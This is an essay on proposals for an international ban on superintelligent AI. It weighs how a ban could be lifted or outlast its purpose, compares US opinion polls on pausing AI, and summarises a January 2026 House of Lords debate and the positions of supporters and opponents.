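"Broad scientific consensus" is vague without a number. It could mean, for example, that nine in ten AI researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or less. Only about a quarter did in AI Impacts' latest survey. Many of the researchers best able to judge also work for companies that want to build ASI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could assess the evidence instead, but governments would first have to agree to accept its verdict.

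Public buy-in requires deciding which public to ask. An uncontrolled ASI would endanger people everywhere, so a majority in the United States could not consent on behalf of people in Nigeria or Brazil.

The draft treaty gives the conditions for lifting the ban only in its commentary. The articles make the agreement indefinite, and only the Executive Council can amend them, by consensus. All members could attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore their recommendations. Scher and colleagues think the consensus rule would protect the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it. But the technical body could raise the training limits through a quicker procedure unless the council vetoed the change. Repeated increases could therefore weaken the ban without anyone formally ending it.

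### Proof before building

Scientists have sometimes shown that a potentially dangerous step was safe before taking it. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that any such fire would lose heat too quickly to spread, and they were right. They could do this because they understood the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent machine would behave.

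Without a theory, the evidence has to come from weaker systems. The draft treaty would limit new models to fewer than 10²⁴ operations, so researchers would gather their evidence from systems far less capable than the one they wanted to approve.

Scher and colleagues' last two stages offer a partial solution. The world would first work on the unsolved problems, then apply the solutions in building ASI. A monitored project could make its systems more capable in small steps, and stop if a safety method failed. By then the ban would have become a licence for a single developer. Ending the ban this way is reasonable if failures give some warning, but the small steps would not help if a safety method first failed at a step where failure was fatal.

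### Too early or too late

A company that expects to earn billions from ASI gains from every month cut from the ban, so it has good reason to pay for lobbying. The benefit of waiting is spread over everyone, so few people will campaign full-time for it.

Fear of a military rival could end a ban even faster. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded more than 50 devices in about two months. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to compare the danger of a rival's secret ASI project with the danger of ending the agreement and building ASI themselves. A government in that position might lift the ban even if none of the safety conditions had been met.

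A ban can also outlast the reason for it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling and to reconsider the decision by 1990. Its scientists worked out a cautious way to set catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994, but the moratorium stayed. Lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes, and many members had come to oppose whaling as cruel or did not trust the whalers to report their catches. Supporters of whaling say that keeping the moratorium is bad faith, while opponents say that they learned more about whales. People could likewise come to value a world without ASI for reasons unrelated to safety.

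A ban can last just as long if ending it depends on somebody else's work. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power stations until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste permanently. Decades later, the country still had no permanent store for it. A legislature can also repeal its own condition before it is met, as Wisconsin did in 2016 with a similar law it had passed in 1983.

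Bostrom gives the strongest reason to worry about a permanent ban. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. If most of the value of the future depends on getting there, stopping forever would lose most of it, even if nobody died.

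Someone who accepts this has to subtract the risk of a permanent ban from the reduction in extinction risk. If a ban lowered the chance of extinction by five percentage points but had a 2% chance of never ending, its net benefit would be only about three points.

But the argument applies only to a ban that nobody could ever lift. Bostrom's own "Astronomical Waste" implies that even a delay of several centuries would lose very little. A law that Congress can repeal is unlikely to last that long, though a ban enforced by a world authority with complete surveillance might. The argument also assumes that people could not reach a similar future by slower means. If ordinary science could reach it in a thousand years, even a permanent ban on ASI would only delay it.

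### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons", passed in 1994, had a ten-year sunset clause, and Congress let it expire in 2004. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974, an emergency measure, would also have expired without renewal, but Parliament kept renewing it and passing new versions until a permanent law replaced it in 2001.

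A sunset clause mainly changes what happens if politicians cannot agree. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of supporting a ban, independently of one another. A ban that needs renewal has a 34% chance of surviving, because all three must support it, while a permanent ban has a 97% chance, because repeal needs all three to oppose it. In practice, one party often controls more than one of them, which narrows the gap.

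A scheduled review avoids this problem if the ban stays in force until someone votes to end it. Regular reviews also justify a stricter test for lifting the ban, because a later review can correct a mistaken refusal. In the earlier example, a working machine was worth 100 units and a catastrophe −400. Suppose ASI carries a 2% risk of catastrophe if researchers have learned to control it, and 50% if they have not. Building it is then worth 90 units in the first case and −150 in the second.

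If refusing means never building ASI, reviewers should lift the ban once they are more than 62.5% sure that researchers have succeeded. If it means waiting three years for another review, a mistaken refusal loses only 6 units, at 2 units a year. Reviewers should then keep the ban until they are about 96% sure, provided that the next review is likely to get the answer right.

Legislators could set different defaults for different parts of the law. The ban on building ASI should continue unless repealed, because the consequences could be irreversible if it lapsed through a failure to agree. Powers to interview scientists or monitor computers should expire unless renewed, since officials rarely give up such powers voluntarily and a legislature can restore them if needed.

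Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that allows for a much longer one, because leaders can shorten a long halt if the problem proves easier than expected. That works only if the review of the halt is a real decision, with published evidence and a vote.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Poll results on public buy-in depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Support for stopping is highest in polls from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban, and from the progressive firm Data for Progress, whose poll is reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Support is lower in a survey for Politico, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and lower still in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*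 (2026). A sixth poll, in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), covered the speed of development and what the government's priorities should be.

| Pollster | Date and sample | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or other options including fast, unregulated development | 64% not until proven safe, 5% fast and unregulated |
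| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Published September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI temporarily and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, in The Blaze | 13 to 15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| YouGov, in CBS News | 16 to 18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | Several options, including slowing down and stopping completely | Most common view is to slow down, with very few for stopping completely |
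| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Published October 2026, adults | Development is too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Offering a middle option changes poll results substantially. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted to stop or slow down, but most of them chose slowing down. A poll that offers only a pause or full speed counts many of those people as supporters of a pause. The word "completely" probably lowered the CBS figure, because it suggests giving up existing products too.

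The polls also asked about different things. The Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI, which nobody uses, while Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which some people might take to include the chatbot on their phone. Data for Progress combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so its 68% does not measure support for the ban alone.

People also tend to agree with whatever sounds responsible. In its longer analysis of the same survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both policies, even though a company cannot pause development and continue it slowly at the same time. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation,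 polled 2,444 adults to try to reproduce a YouGov result on pausing some AI research. About 51% were in favour, compared with roughly 60% in YouGov's polls, and Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference.

Across the polls, hardly anyone wants faster development, and majorities in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This is unusually good evidence because the question included a drawback, and it suggests that licensing would be more popular than a ban. The table has no question about whether people would accept a ban that delayed medical treatments or sent researchers to prison.

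Americans also see reasons to continue developing AI. CBS News reports that most think their country must develop AI faster than China and that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs. A politician could find majority support both for slowing down and for staying ahead, but could not satisfy both majorities.

### The Lords debate of January 2026

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked the British government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, shows that five of the ten members who spoke before the minister supported a moratorium. Most of the others accepted that superintelligence was dangerous but doubted that a moratorium would work.

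Hunt cited Mary Warnock's committee on human fertilisation, which proposed in 1984 that nobody should experiment on an embryo after 14 days. Researchers could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long then, so the committee settled the moral question before it became urgent. Later history also supports him, since scientists came close to the limit in 2016 and stopped, and Britain's fertility regulator has since proposed extending it to 28 days. But a limit on AI would be much harder to apply, because deciding whether a machine is nearly superintelligent is much harder than counting an embryo's days.

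Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, argued that rules on how a machine is used would fail once the machine was cleverer than the regulator. He also wrongly claimed that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol within two years; universal membership took until 2009. The protocol still shows that rivals can cooperate, but not that they can all do so quickly.

The Bishop of Hereford thought that good decisions require wisdom and love as well as intelligence. He wanted a moratorium to last until developers could build these virtues into machines and shut the machines down safely. Engineers could test the shutdown, but his moratorium might never end because nobody knows how to test a machine for love.

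The Conservative Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable, but impossible in the short term with Trump in the White House. She wanted researchers to be required to report their progress to the government. Lord Tarassenko, an independent member, considered a moratorium unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of ASI, and a consultation on giving the government's AI Security Institute legal power to test companies' models. Both peers' proposals would be useful preparation for a ban, since a government could hardly enforce one without knowing what the laboratories in its country were developing.

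Lord Markham, also a Conservative, worried most about North Korea or al-Qaeda building ASI while Western countries held back. He argued that building ASI takes fewer resources than building a nuclear weapon and is easier to hide. That is doubtful today, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, but it could become true if training keeps getting cheaper. Also, he was objecting to a one-sided moratorium, while Hunt had asked for an international one.

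Lord Patel, another independent, said that moratoriums do not work and that medicine needs AI to understand how proteins cause disease. A ban on ASI would still allow specialised tools for that work. Labour's Lord Stevenson objected that people have a deep need to inquire and discover, and asked the minister to confirm that the government would not suppress ASI.

The minister, Baroness Lloyd, announced no plan for a moratorium. She defended regulating most AI at the point of use and said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She argued that being competitive in AI would keep Britain safest. Competitiveness would help against a hostile country with better technology, but it would not address the risk that a British company might lose control of its own AI system.

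### Supporters, slowers and opponents

Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2025 statement, so they support a prohibition that could end. On the day Sanders introduced his bill, Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act without waiting for another warning. Some employees of AI companies support the bill too. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". That is a weaker commitment than the bill's permanent ban.

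Support for a ban is harder to measure in the British Parliament. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign. But ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not mention a ban. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean investment in British AI, official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails. The letter from more than 70 members supporting Sobel's bill is better evidence of support for a ban.

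Amodei and Altman want to slow development without forbidding ASI. In February 2026 Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause on similar terms. Such promises are easy to make while nobody expects the condition to be met. Treaty negotiators can still use them, because a company that has promised to stop if its rivals do would find it awkward to oppose an agreement that binds them all.

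Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people might be unable to keep control of a vastly superior intelligence. VOA reports that he called on researchers to change course but did not call for a ban. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a ban herself.

Trump is the most powerful opponent. He rejects "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports. He calls it "almost completely good" but admits some danger, saying "we have to watch it". His officials want existing regulators to oversee AI. According to Forkast, the G20 countries endorsed principles in September that advise against creating new regulators for AI, which the Sanders and Casar bill would do.

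Parts of the industry are spending money to resist regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who oppose strict AI laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman is therefore helping to pay for campaigns against some of the laws that might slow frontier AI development, although Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to slow it.
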